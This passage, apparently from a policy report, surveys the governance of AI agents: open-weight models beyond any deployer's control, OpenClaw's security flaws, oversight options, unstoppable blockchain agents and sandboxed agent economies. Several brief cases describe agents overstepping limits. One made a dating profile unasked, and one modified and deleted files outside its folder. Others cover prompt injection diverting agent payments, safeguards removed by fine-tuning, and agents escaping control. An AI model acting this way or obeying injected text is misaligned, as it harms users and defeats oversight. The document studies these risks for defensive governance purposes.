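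Competition law is better suited to cases where a platform favours its own agents. A simple test is whether the platform's own agent would meet the rules the platform sets for other agents. If Amazon requires outside agents to identify themselves and protect passwords, its own agents can do the same. A ban on all purchases by outside agents is hard to see as a safety measure. Some differences in treatment may be legitimate, because Amazon can inspect its own agent's code and shut it down, but an outside developer could offer an audit and a way to suspend its agent in return for access. Competition cases usually take years, and the plaintiff may have to show that the platform dominates its market. A small developer could go out of business before the case ends, so a regulator would do better to require equal treatment in advance.

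A bank generally earns its fee whichever agent makes the purchase, while a marketplace may lose advertising revenue when an outside agent does. Denton's proposal is therefore easier to justify than Amazon's ban. However, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have all announced plans to build payments into agents, and they may come to prefer agents that use their systems.

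## Agents that run on open-weight models outside a developer's control

A bank or a shop can refuse an agent wherever it runs, but a model provider can cut off only the agents that use its servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run an agent on them without an account with the developer.

Most governance proposals assume that a deployer runs the agent and can see and stop it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, gives two reasons for this assumption: in 2024 the most capable models were available only through deployers, and using a deployer was often easier than running a model oneself.

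The capability gap has since narrowed. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that it is no longer safe to assume these models are six months behind American ones in areas critical to national security, particularly cybersecurity.

Suppose the scammer in the earlier example, whose agent posed as a landlord, had used a downloaded model. The bank would still see the transfer, but it would have no deployer to contact. The police would have no log to read unless they seized the scammer's computer, and until then only the scammer could switch the agent off.

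Developers also lose control of a model when they release its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company hosting a model can fix a fault for every user at once, while a fix for an open-weight model reaches only those who install it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The House chairmen say this costs a few thousand dollars in computing power for one leading Chinese model. Some users weaken the safeguards by accident, because even training on harmless data can erode them.

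### Three arrangements

People may call an agent "self-hosted" when only the software around the model runs on their own computer. Where the model itself runs greatly affects who else can see or stop the agent.

| Arrangement | What others can see | Who can stop it, apart from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted software that calls a hosted model | The model provider sees the text that the model reads and writes | The model provider, by closing the account |
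| Open-weight model on rented hardware | The compute provider sees who is paying and how much processing they use | The compute provider, by shutting off the machine |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Banks, shops and other services see only the requests they receive | Nobody, although a service can refuse requests |

A provider that hosts the model for someone else's agent software has less control over the agent than a full deployer does. The agent's actions start from the user's computer, so the provider can't attach an identifier to an email or hold back a payment. If the provider closes the user's account, the user can connect the software to another provider's model and keep the agent's memory.

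Some companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. Their customers belong in the first row of the table, because these companies can read customers' text and close their accounts.

Only the user of a fully local agent can see everything it does. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few cloud companies that run leading models. A fully local agent produces no such traffic, and the paper also concludes that outsiders can see less as agents move onto local hardware.

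Hardware still limits what a local agent can do. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk of misuse at the frontier to come from well-resourced groups. Someone with an ordinary home computer has to use a smaller, weaker model.

### How widely companies use open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to adapt, and they lead worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, according to The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The House investigation examined three American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and uses one for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery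 company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models. A model's name can also obscure its origin. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

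The findings cover only three companies, which the investigators described as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Many of the uses they found, such as summarising support calls, also involve little agency. The chairmen are mainly concerned about dependence on China, but keeping track of agents would be equally difficult if they ran on an American open-weight model.

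The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The list would help a company that buys an agent check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

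### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw, a free agent program, in November 2025, and it became one of the most popular self-hosted agents of 2026. Users send it instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and it can read their email, manage their calendars and run commands on their computers. By March it had 247,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) on the software platform GitHub. People usually connect it to a hosted model such as Claude, but it also works with a model running on their own machine.

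OpenClaw needs broad permissions to be useful, and this has caused many of its problems. Users can add "skills", which are instructions for particular tasks. Cisco's security researchers found that one third-party skill secretly sent data elsewhere. A student who had told his agent to explore platforms for agents discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. In March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

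The security firm Trail of Bits has since confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, none of them critical, and the maintainers fixed all those they could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The auditors found that permissions did not always carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps. They also concluded that an agent should keep rechecking its permissions during a long task, so that it loses access as soon as the user withdraws it.

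But the version released in August still left the sandbox off by default. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a later test in which one user ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a small Qwen model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside the folder it was supposed to work in. This was a single informal test, but the sandbox was off, a default that many ordinary users probably never change.

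These problems arise because each user has to do the deployer's job, whereas a company that ran OpenClaw for its customers could turn on every sandbox in one update. They have little to do with open weights, and most could also occur with a hosted model.

### Extending oversight to agents without a deployer

Chan and colleagues suggested four ways to extend their visibility measures to agents that users deploy themselves. Each can be assessed by how it would affect a careless user and a determined wrongdoer. The careless user has installed OpenClaw, given it access to email and a credit card, and left the sandbox off.

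In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into South Korean financial firms, and by mid-October had exposed about 100,000 personal records at 16 of them (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that tests security autonomously, with models from three companies. The models were DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Chan and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a user might combine systems from several suppliers, none of which would look important enough on its own to need oversight.

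#### Compute providers

Chan and colleagues worry most about large deployments, because a user with a vast number of agents can have a large impact. These deployments also use enough processing power for a compute provider to notice. The provider could then ask the customer whether it was running agents and, if so, request proof that it had identifiers or logs in place.

This would not affect a careless user who runs a single agent at home, which takes very little computing power. It would hinder a wrongdoer who needs thousands of agents at once, but that person could stay below the threshold by renting a little computing power from each of several providers. The wrongdoer could also lie about what the machines are doing, and a provider that doesn't inspect what customers run would have trouble checking.

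Closer monitoring by compute providers would create a serious privacy problem. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues note that monitoring their customers would therefore amount to monitoring much of society. The providers might also store the information they collect insecurely. For these reasons, oversight by compute providers makes most sense for very large deployments, with providers questioning the customer before they inspect anything.

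#### Tool and service providers

Banks, shops and other services could refuse agents that lack an identifier or other safeguards. This works well when users are merely careless, because a bank's spending limit applies wherever the model runs. For high-risk actions, Chan and colleagues would consider requiring proof that a human is involved, though they warn that agents may learn to forge identity documents.

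These conditions can stop a wrongdoer only if the wrongdoer needs the provider's cooperation. A laboratory that handles pathogens can refuse an order from an unidentified agent, so the customer has to find another. The Korean firms never agreed to serve the attacker's agents, so conditions on access would have made no difference. Better security might have helped, since, according to Park, regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed.

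Strict conditions could also push people back towards a few approved deployers, which may keep excessive logs or serve some users badly, such as speakers of a language their agents handle poorly. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring identifiers only for the riskiest tools and focusing more on businesses than on personal use.

#### Free identifiers

People who run their own agents could still give them identifiers if getting one were free and easy. The model for this is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections. Chan and colleagues credit it with helping to spread encryption across the web. They want funding and technical support for open-source software that would do the same for agents.

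A careless user would benefit only if the agent software requested an identifier automatically. OpenClaw could do this by default, and if the agent then overloaded a shop's website, the shop would have a way to report the problem.

A wrongdoer could get a free identifier as easily as anyone else. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address but not whether they are honest, and fraudulent sites use its certificates too. An automatic identifier for agents would similarly let a shop recognize an agent it had dealt with before, without showing who is behind it. Shops could trust identifiers with a long clean record more, which would make a new one less useful to a scammer.

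#### Lighter liability

The law could treat users who adopt safeguards more leniently, instead of having services refuse agents that lack them. If such a user's agent caused harm, a court or regulator would take the safeguards into account. US regulators can already reduce fines under health privacy law for organisations that followed recognised security practices, and the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy proposed shielding companies that follow best practice from private lawsuits.

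Reducing liability for users who keep logs would probably influence businesses, which have lawyers and insurers to tell them about it. Careless home users are unlikely to have thought about liability, so agent software would have to provide the precautions by default. Wrongdoers already expect to break the law and hope not to be caught, so the promise of a smaller penalty would not persuade them to keep logs.

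Victims could lose compensation if relief from liability went too far. Someone whose savings disappear because of an agent's mistake loses just as much even if the agent's user kept good records. Reducing fines but not compensation would avoid this problem and still give businesses a reason to comply.

### Decisions before release

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its parameters later, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When deciding whether to release a model's weights, the developer therefore has to address many of the risks that it could manage through monitoring and shutdown if it hosted the model. The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint project of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, adapts risk management to this situation, but only for open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or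 match those of frontier models.

Tse and colleagues assess the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could do with it, and how well society could cope. They want test results to trigger extra caution at a lower level of capability than for a closed model, because the developer can't monitor or restrict use after release. If a hosted model shows some skill at hacking, its provider can watch for attacks and ban accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and use that skill.

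The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right that open release doesn't make agents go wrong more often, but it leaves no provider to step in when one does.

Z.AI is also known as Zhipu, and CrowdStrike linked its GLM-5.3 model to the Korean attacks. According to the House chairmen, the US standards agency NIST judged one of Z.AI's models the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber operations. Z.AI is helping to write a standard that others may use to judge it, as OpenAI did in 2023. The framework would be more convincing if Z.AI published its latest models' scores and its reasons for releasing them.

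### Agents that hold their own keys and funds

The user of a fully local agent can switch it off, but *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents on blockchain networks that no single party can stop, not even the person who launched them. Such an agent holds the secret key to its own cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own computing power. It can run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Networks that pay people in digital tokens for the use of their hardware can supply the machines.

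Some early versions of these agents exist. Truth Terminal, which the researcher Andy Ayrey began as performance art, ran a social media account and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a token whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue tokens to fund themselves and can create new agents, and the person who deploys an agent can't shut it down alone.

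Hu and Rong warn of an accountability gap, because responsibility is spread across designers, hardware owners, the people who run the network and those who buy the tokens, and each can say that the agent was outside their control. Hu and Rong treat an agent's independence as a matter of degree that depends on how well the underlying systems resist interference.

Most such agents probably still have weak points. An agent that relies on a hosted model stops when the provider closes its account, whereas open weights can be run without that provider. An agent that holds cryptocurrency needs an exchange to convert it into ordinary money. Sealed hardware can also help with oversight, since it can prove to outsiders which program is running. A shop could use that proof to check that an agent's program includes a particular spending limit.

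The person who launches such an agent knowingly gives up the ability to stop it, so it seems fair to hold that person responsible for the harm that follows. This is in line with Shavit and colleagues' suggestion to settle who is responsible before anyone loses control. Holding the launcher responsible would deter a known entrepreneur much more than an anonymous one.

### The case for openness

Running an open-weight model locally also avoids a privacy problem that the other proposals create, because it keeps the record of what an agent does off a deployer's servers. This matters to a patient asking about an illness or a lawyer handling a client's files. The benefit largely disappears if the agent sends everything to a hosted model, as OpenClaw often does.

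Open-weight models also help competition. A small company can build on one without paying to train its own, and can adapt it to languages and specialised work that large developers neglect. The two House chairmen acknowledge this appeal. They found that no American developer yet matched the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility, and they recommend developing American open-weight models as well as restricting Chinese ones.

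Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms. If a provider raises its prices, blocks a customer or withdraws a model, people who have downloaded a model can keep using it. The chairmen worry about a new dependence on China, where some developers have begun requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. But IANS notes that a model a company has already downloaded keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions.

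Researchers need open weights for some work on how models function, because it requires direct access to the parameters. Defenders can also run an open-weight model inside their own network to look for flaws in their systems, without describing those flaws to another company.

Most of these benefits don't require releasing the most dangerous models. A small business that wants to sort its email privately doesn't need a model that can break into a bank's systems. Extra caution about releasing the few models near the frontier would therefore have little effect on most users, though security teams would lose some of the tools that attackers may get elsewhere.

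## Sandboxed economies for agents that trade with each other

A market can go wrong even if every agent in it has a responsible user and a provider able to stop it. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept changing their prices in response to each other until both offered the same biology textbook for $24 million. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the case as amusing and harmless in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. With more capable agents and more money at stake, a similar loop could do real damage.

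*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes designing the markets where agents trade so that such failures stay contained. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with each other. This kind of sandbox partly separates a market from the human economy, whereas the sandboxes in earlier sections isolate a program from other computers.

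### How agents fail together

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can conflict, and agents that should compete can collude.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when each is good at its job. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

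As an example of conflict, they cite a test in which agents shared a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from running out only 54% of the time.

The best real-world evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt self-adjusting pricing software in 2017. Margins rose by 9% across areas with any competition, and by 28% where only two stations competed. The software had apparently learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, without anyone telling it to collude.

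Failures can also spread quickly. In the flash crash of 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms made the crash worse but did not cause it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a similar crash among AI agents could spill over into the human economy.

### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they arose on their own, and by how permeable they are. Permeability is how much events inside the economy and events outside it can affect each other.

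| | Mostly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A simulated market for testing agents | A supervised pilot in which agents trade real goods within limits |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade mainly with each other because dealing with people is slow | Shopping and business agents that join existing markets |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous, permeable agent economy by default, meaning that agents would simply take part in the ordinary economy. Companies are already releasing agents and adopting shared protocols that let them deal with each other. No single company or user controls how permeable the agent economy becomes. A shop that refused to trade with agents would lose customers to its rivals and have little effect on the wider economy, so limiting that permeability would require many parties to agree. Tomašev and colleagues want them to reach that agreement before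 the default becomes established.

### Equal budgets and shared goals

One proposed design uses auctions to share out scarce resources, such as computing power or access to data. Each user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency, however wealthy the user is. If two agents want the same holiday flat, one can give way in return for some of the other's currency and spend it later on something its user cares about more.

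The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" that a fair division passes if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana's agent wins some computing time for 70, leaving her 30, and Ben's wins access to a dataset for 40, leaving him 60. The auction passes if neither would swap their purchase and remaining credits for the other's.

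Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets don't make agents equally skilled. The envy test can miss this problem. If Ben's agent had carelessly bid 90 for the dataset, Ben would have only 10 credits left but might still prefer the dataset to Ana's computing time. The auction would pass the test even though a better agent would have saved him 50 credits. People who don't have or want an agent would need some other way to take part.

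A second design directs a market towards a social goal. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that governments should organise economic effort around "missions" such as tackling climate change. In an agent market, the operator could pay agents in a special currency for contributing to such a mission. Payment would also have to reach agents that helped indirectly, for instance by supplying data to the agent that found the solution.

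Any such reward needs careful design, because an agent paid to reduce a university's use of grid electricity could earn the money by switching on diesel generators. Critics of missions that people carry out have also found that these missions tend to favour chosen industries, rely too much on top-down direction and harm goals they leave out. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge these criticisms, and that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many of the areas where people have proposed them.

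### Credentials and reputation

Agents also need a reason to trust strangers. Under the proposal, a marketplace could give a seller's agent a signed digital credential after each completed sale. A buyer's agent could check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace that issued it. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might ban trade with unregistered agents.

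If every user received an equal starting budget, someone could collect extra budgets by opening more accounts. Users would therefore have to prove that they are real and have only one account, perhaps through iris scans or by having already verified people vouch for them. Once users are verified, zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could limit what their agents reveal. For example, a buyer's agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget, which the seller could otherwise use to raise the price.

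In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how long such records should last. A permanent record deters cheating, but it could also shut an agent out of trade for one accidental breach, or concentrate trade among a few agents with long histories. Agents might also erase or falsify their records.

### A pricing error and a cap at the border

The last part of the design is the border, where a separate currency would let the operator control how quickly money leaves the agent market. Inside the market, automated overseers would monitor trades and flag suspicious ones. A second automated layer could freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

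A hypothetical example shows what a limit on transfers can do. Agents trade computing time in a currency they can exchange for pounds. One seller's agent misplaces a decimal point and charges ten times the normal price. Other sellers' agents copy it, and buyers' agents pay because the new price seems to be the going rate. Buyers overpay by £1,000 in the first minute, and the amount doubles every minute as the error spreads. The sellers' agents immediately exchange the extra money for pounds.

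When the operator notices, it halts trading and refunds any money still in the sandbox. The table compares the buyers' losses with no cap and with a cap of £20,000 a minute on all transfers out. The figures are for the worst case, in which nobody else is using any of the cap.

| Trading stops after | Loss without a cap | Loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | £31,000 | £31,000 |
| 10 minutes | £1,023,000 | £131,000 |
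| 15 minutes | £32,767,000 | £231,000 |

The cap makes no difference in the first five minutes because the sums are still small. After that, the overpayments keep doubling, but the cap limits further losses to £20,000 a minute. The cap therefore helps most when the operator is slow to notice, which matters because even developers watching their own agents have struggled to detect problems.

The same cap also delays honest sellers on a normal day. If they want to withdraw £30,000 a minute for eight hours, £4.8 million is queued by the end of the day, and the last seller to ask waits four hours to be paid. Raising the cap to £30,000 would remove the queue, but a ten-minute error would then cause a larger loss, £181,000. If such errors are rare, the higher cap is probably the better choice. Freezing only the proceeds of trades at unusual prices would delay fewer honest sellers, provided the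 overseers can tell which prices are wrong.

A cap stops money from crossing the market's border, but the error can still spread if an agent outside uses the inflated price to estimate what computing time costs. A cap is also useless against collusion, because each payment is modest and looks normal. Other rules may help with collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which limiting traders to a coarser set of prices hindered it.

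### Experiments with agent markets

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how well agents trade. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer had requirements, such as certain dishes from a Mexican restaurant with live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions and pay. An order that missed any requirement counted as worthless, so the customer lost the whole price.

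When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But when the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

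The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. They hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a business gains more from a faster agent than from better food. A market operator could remove much of this advantage by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, which is a good reason to design these markets deliberately.

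The researchers also had businesses try to manipulate customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The models date from 2024 and 2025, the businesses were invented and nobody learned from one purchase to the next, so the exact figures may be a poor guide to today's markets. But the differences between models matter, because customers in a real market will also have agents of different quality.

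Other researchers have studied what happens when such agents bargain. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate over real consumer products, and Hadfield and Koh report that it found large disparities in the deals different models obtained. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested agent bargaining with real people's belongings. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and how they liked to negotiate. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets on Slack. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the agents made 186 deals worth over $4,000.

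In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Haiku 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than Haiku agents and got better terms. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the difference probably comes from the models rather than the people who had them.

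The participants with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. This was a small experiment among colleagues trading things like a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, but the result is worrying for markets that rely on complaints or reputation to expose bad service, because people who don't know they got a poor deal won't complain. To spot the problem, somebody would have to compare results across many users, which a market operator could do more easily than any single customer.

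Tomašev and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which wealthier people buy better agents, which then make them wealthier still. Giving everyone the same starting budget would not stop the loop. Fixed prices might do more to help people with weak agents, because they leave nothing to haggle over, but they would also rule out some of the tailored deals that make agents useful.

### What economists expect

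Agents could bring real markets closer to the ideal ones in textbooks, because they can compare many more products and prices than a person would. Hadfield and Koh's main concern is that an agent's estimate of what its user wants is never exact, so some people will get the wrong goods. If the mistakes are random and each buyer is small, they largely cancel out, and prices still reflect what people want. But if millions of agents share a bias towards one marketplace, prices may reflect that bias instead.

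More searching doesn't always make up for an agent's imperfect understanding of its user. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. When enough qualities matter, people in the model do better by meeting two candidates in person than by letting a slightly inaccurate clone search an unlimited number.

In bargaining, people gain an advantage by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and it is easier to make an AI agent stubborn than to find a stubborn human. If everyone uses stubborn agents, deals that would have benefited both sides may fail. The companies that supply agents could also profit by selling competing shops pricing agents that are good at colluding to keep prices high.

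Hadfield and Koh also expect agents to change the size of companies. The difficulty of coordinating many people helps limit how big a firm can grow. If agents make coordination much easier, an economy of many specialised firms could suddenly become one of a few giant firms working across many industries. Trade that would have taken place in a market might then happen inside a single company, where market rules would not apply.

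Much of this is theory, and Hadfield and Koh present it as questions for research. Some effects could also benefit consumers. In one model they discuss, the distortions in agents' choices lower prices enough to leave buyers better off overall.

### Can a sandbox be useful and safe?

A sealed market protects people outside it but can't deliver anything to them. It can still be useful for research. The Magentic Marketplace was sealed, and it revealed the bias towards first offers without any real customer losing money. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the limit of sealed markets but overstate it when they write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless." In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) see simulated economies as a way to test for manipulation, collusion and cascading failures in advance. But they found few simulations that researchers keep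 checking against real data, so a market that works in simulation may still fail outside.

A market that does deliver something cannot be fully sealed, because goods, money and prices have to cross the border. Agents can also avoid the market altogether. If sellers find the four-hour wait in the example too long, they will move to a market without a cap. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes such a market, built on a blockchain and open to anyone, in which agents own assets and have identities independent of any human operator. A strict border could therefore protect only the most cautious traders. Governments could require agents to use approved markets, but they would have trouble enforcing this on agents without a deployer.

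A sandboxed market can harm people outside it because it works well. If its agents offer cheap bookkeeping to outside businesses, human bookkeepers may lose their jobs without any crash or fraud, and a transfer cap would not help them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend training and a stronger social safety net, but admit that retraining has had limited success with displaced workers.

Someone also has to decide what the market is for. Equal budgets embody one view of fairness, and a mission puts one goal ahead of others. Even the cap favours buyers who might be harmed by an error over sellers who want their money quickly. Tomašev and colleagues say that missions should come from consensus and democratic processes, but they don't describe a process that could settle a dispute between, say, supporters of a climate mission and a poor region that wants cheap energy. Leaving the market to develop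 by itself also has political consequences, since it favours those with the best agents, but it doesn't require trusting anyone to control the market.

The proposed pilots largely avoid this difficulty. Agents might manage a university's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. In each case an existing body sets the goal and has to answer complaints about it, and a failure would affect a limited number of people. The farming district would be the most revealing test, because farmers would probably notice if they lost water to a neighbour with a better agent.

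## Field guides and research agendas

In April 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *AI Agent Governance*, one of the earliest overviews of these ideas. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz wrote it as an introduction for people new to the subject and hoped to draw more researchers into the field.

IAPS's field guide begins with two imagined futures. In one, agents remind elderly people to take their medication, and only agents with a unique ID may use financial trading platforms. In the other, a forgotten group of agents keeps thousands of shell companies running for years and drives up property prices by buying abandoned strip malls. IAPS doesn't consider either future especially likely, but thinks progress in governing agents will partly determine which one we get closer to.

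### Five kinds of intervention

IAPS used a literature review and expert interviews to collect possible interventions, then sorted them by what they are meant to achieve.

| Class | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make an agent act in line with the values and interests of the person it serves | Matching a financial agent's appetite for risk to its user's |
| Control | Keep an agent within limits even if it is misaligned or under attack | Rollbacks, part of Chan and colleagues' agent infrastructure |
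| Visibility | Let people see what agents can do and are doing | Agent identifiers, which Chan and colleagues compare to aircraft tail numbers |
| Security and robustness | Protect agents from attack and help them cope with surprises | Giving trusted defenders access to a hacking agent before anyone else |
| Societal integration | Fit agents into the law, the economy and politics | The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose |

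Alignment changes what an agent tends to do, while control limits the damage if alignment fails. IAPS had two reasons to expect such failures. Researchers had found that models trained to refuse harmful requests as chatbots often carried them out when running as agents, and long tasks are harder for people to grade, which weakens training methods that rely on human feedback.

A short fictional story illustrates each of the five classes of intervention, and the intervention works in every story. A freelance writer clicks an icon in an email and learns that a marketing agent sent it. A content moderation agent notices that it is flagging too many posts, pauses itself and writes a summary for the human team. Real agents have been less helpful, and in the UK AI Security Institute's July test the alert came from general security software. Readers would have learned more about the limits of identifiers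 from a story about a scammer who left the identifier off.

### How the capability estimates have aged

IAPS compiled most of its test results in December 2024. In METR's tests, agents matched people on tasks that took people about 30 minutes but completed fewer than a fifth of those that took an hour or more. In a test of AI research engineering, agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. An eight-hour run cost about $123 for an agent, compared with $1,855 for a human expert.

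Some of the guide's figures were already old when it came out. On GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, IAPS gave the best agent's score as 15%, against 92% for people, but the 15% came from a 2023 paper on GPT-4. IAPS mentioned newer results elsewhere, including a reported 71.7% of problems solved on a well-known software test by an agent built on OpenAI's o3.

The estimated rate of progress was also too low. IAPS cited research in which the length of tasks agents could complete doubled every seven months, but METR has since reported a doubling time of four months. Starting from one-hour tasks in April 2025, agents would reach tasks of about seven hours by December 2026 at the slower rate and 32 hours at the faster rate. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

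In the guide, IAPS warned that designers of these tests choose tightly defined problems because they are easy to grade, so a good score can exaggerate how well an agent would do at real work. That warning still applies, and has held up better than the guide's numbers. For example, leading models failed at METR's much less clearly defined task of designing AI evaluations.

### Who works on the subject

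IAPS wrote that only a few researchers were working on agent governance, mostly in civil society organisations, public research institutes and leading AI companies. It didn't count the researchers, but it could name only a few funding programmes. Individual start-ups, by contrast, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build agents.

More people now work on governing AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with a companion report on agents. Many of them also work on other areas of AI safety, so this is not a count of agent specialists.

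The academic literature on governing AI agents is still small. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) searched for work published from 2020 to 2025 and found more than 3,000 papers. Only 54 publications were about governing agents, and 21 of those were peer-reviewed. They label one of the 21 as empirical, a study of how practitioners view the governance of agents in business processes. Their count is probably somewhat low, because they searched for phrases such as "agentic AI governance", which might not appear in a paper on payment permissions.

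### How other guides divide the field

The later guides address different readers. The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026 for scientists, AI developers and officials, and it is meant to guide research funding. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, is for staff testing and deploying agents in their organisations. Raji and Bashir, information scientists at the University of Illinois, write mainly for other scholars.

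| Guide | How it divides the field | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Five purposes of interventions | How well most interventions work, since few had been tested |
| Singapore Consensus, main report | Risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience | Research on policy |
| Singapore Consensus, companion report on agents | Ten principles, spread over design, testing and operation | Agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals, and how to retire agents safely |
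| World Economic Forum | What each deployment is authorised to do, at each stage of its life | The combined effects of many organisations' agents on society |
| Raji and Bashir | Agents as systems that pursue goals or as delegates of a principal, plus privacy and the roles of those involved | Work without peer review, and legal systems outside the common law |

The World Economic Forum says companies often know what an agent can do but haven't decided what it should be allowed to do. It proposes that they write an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each deployment, setting out the agent's scope and permissions, who is accountable for it, what evidence of safety is required and when to review the decision. It advises companies to ask first whether they need an agent, because ordinary automation is more predictable when they can specify every step in advance.

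The World Economic Forum also covers agents that employees build for themselves, which need a formal record once they connect to company systems, work across teams or do something with serious consequences. This requirement could catch the shared agents with inherited access that Elsayed and Jones described, but only if someone notices they exist.

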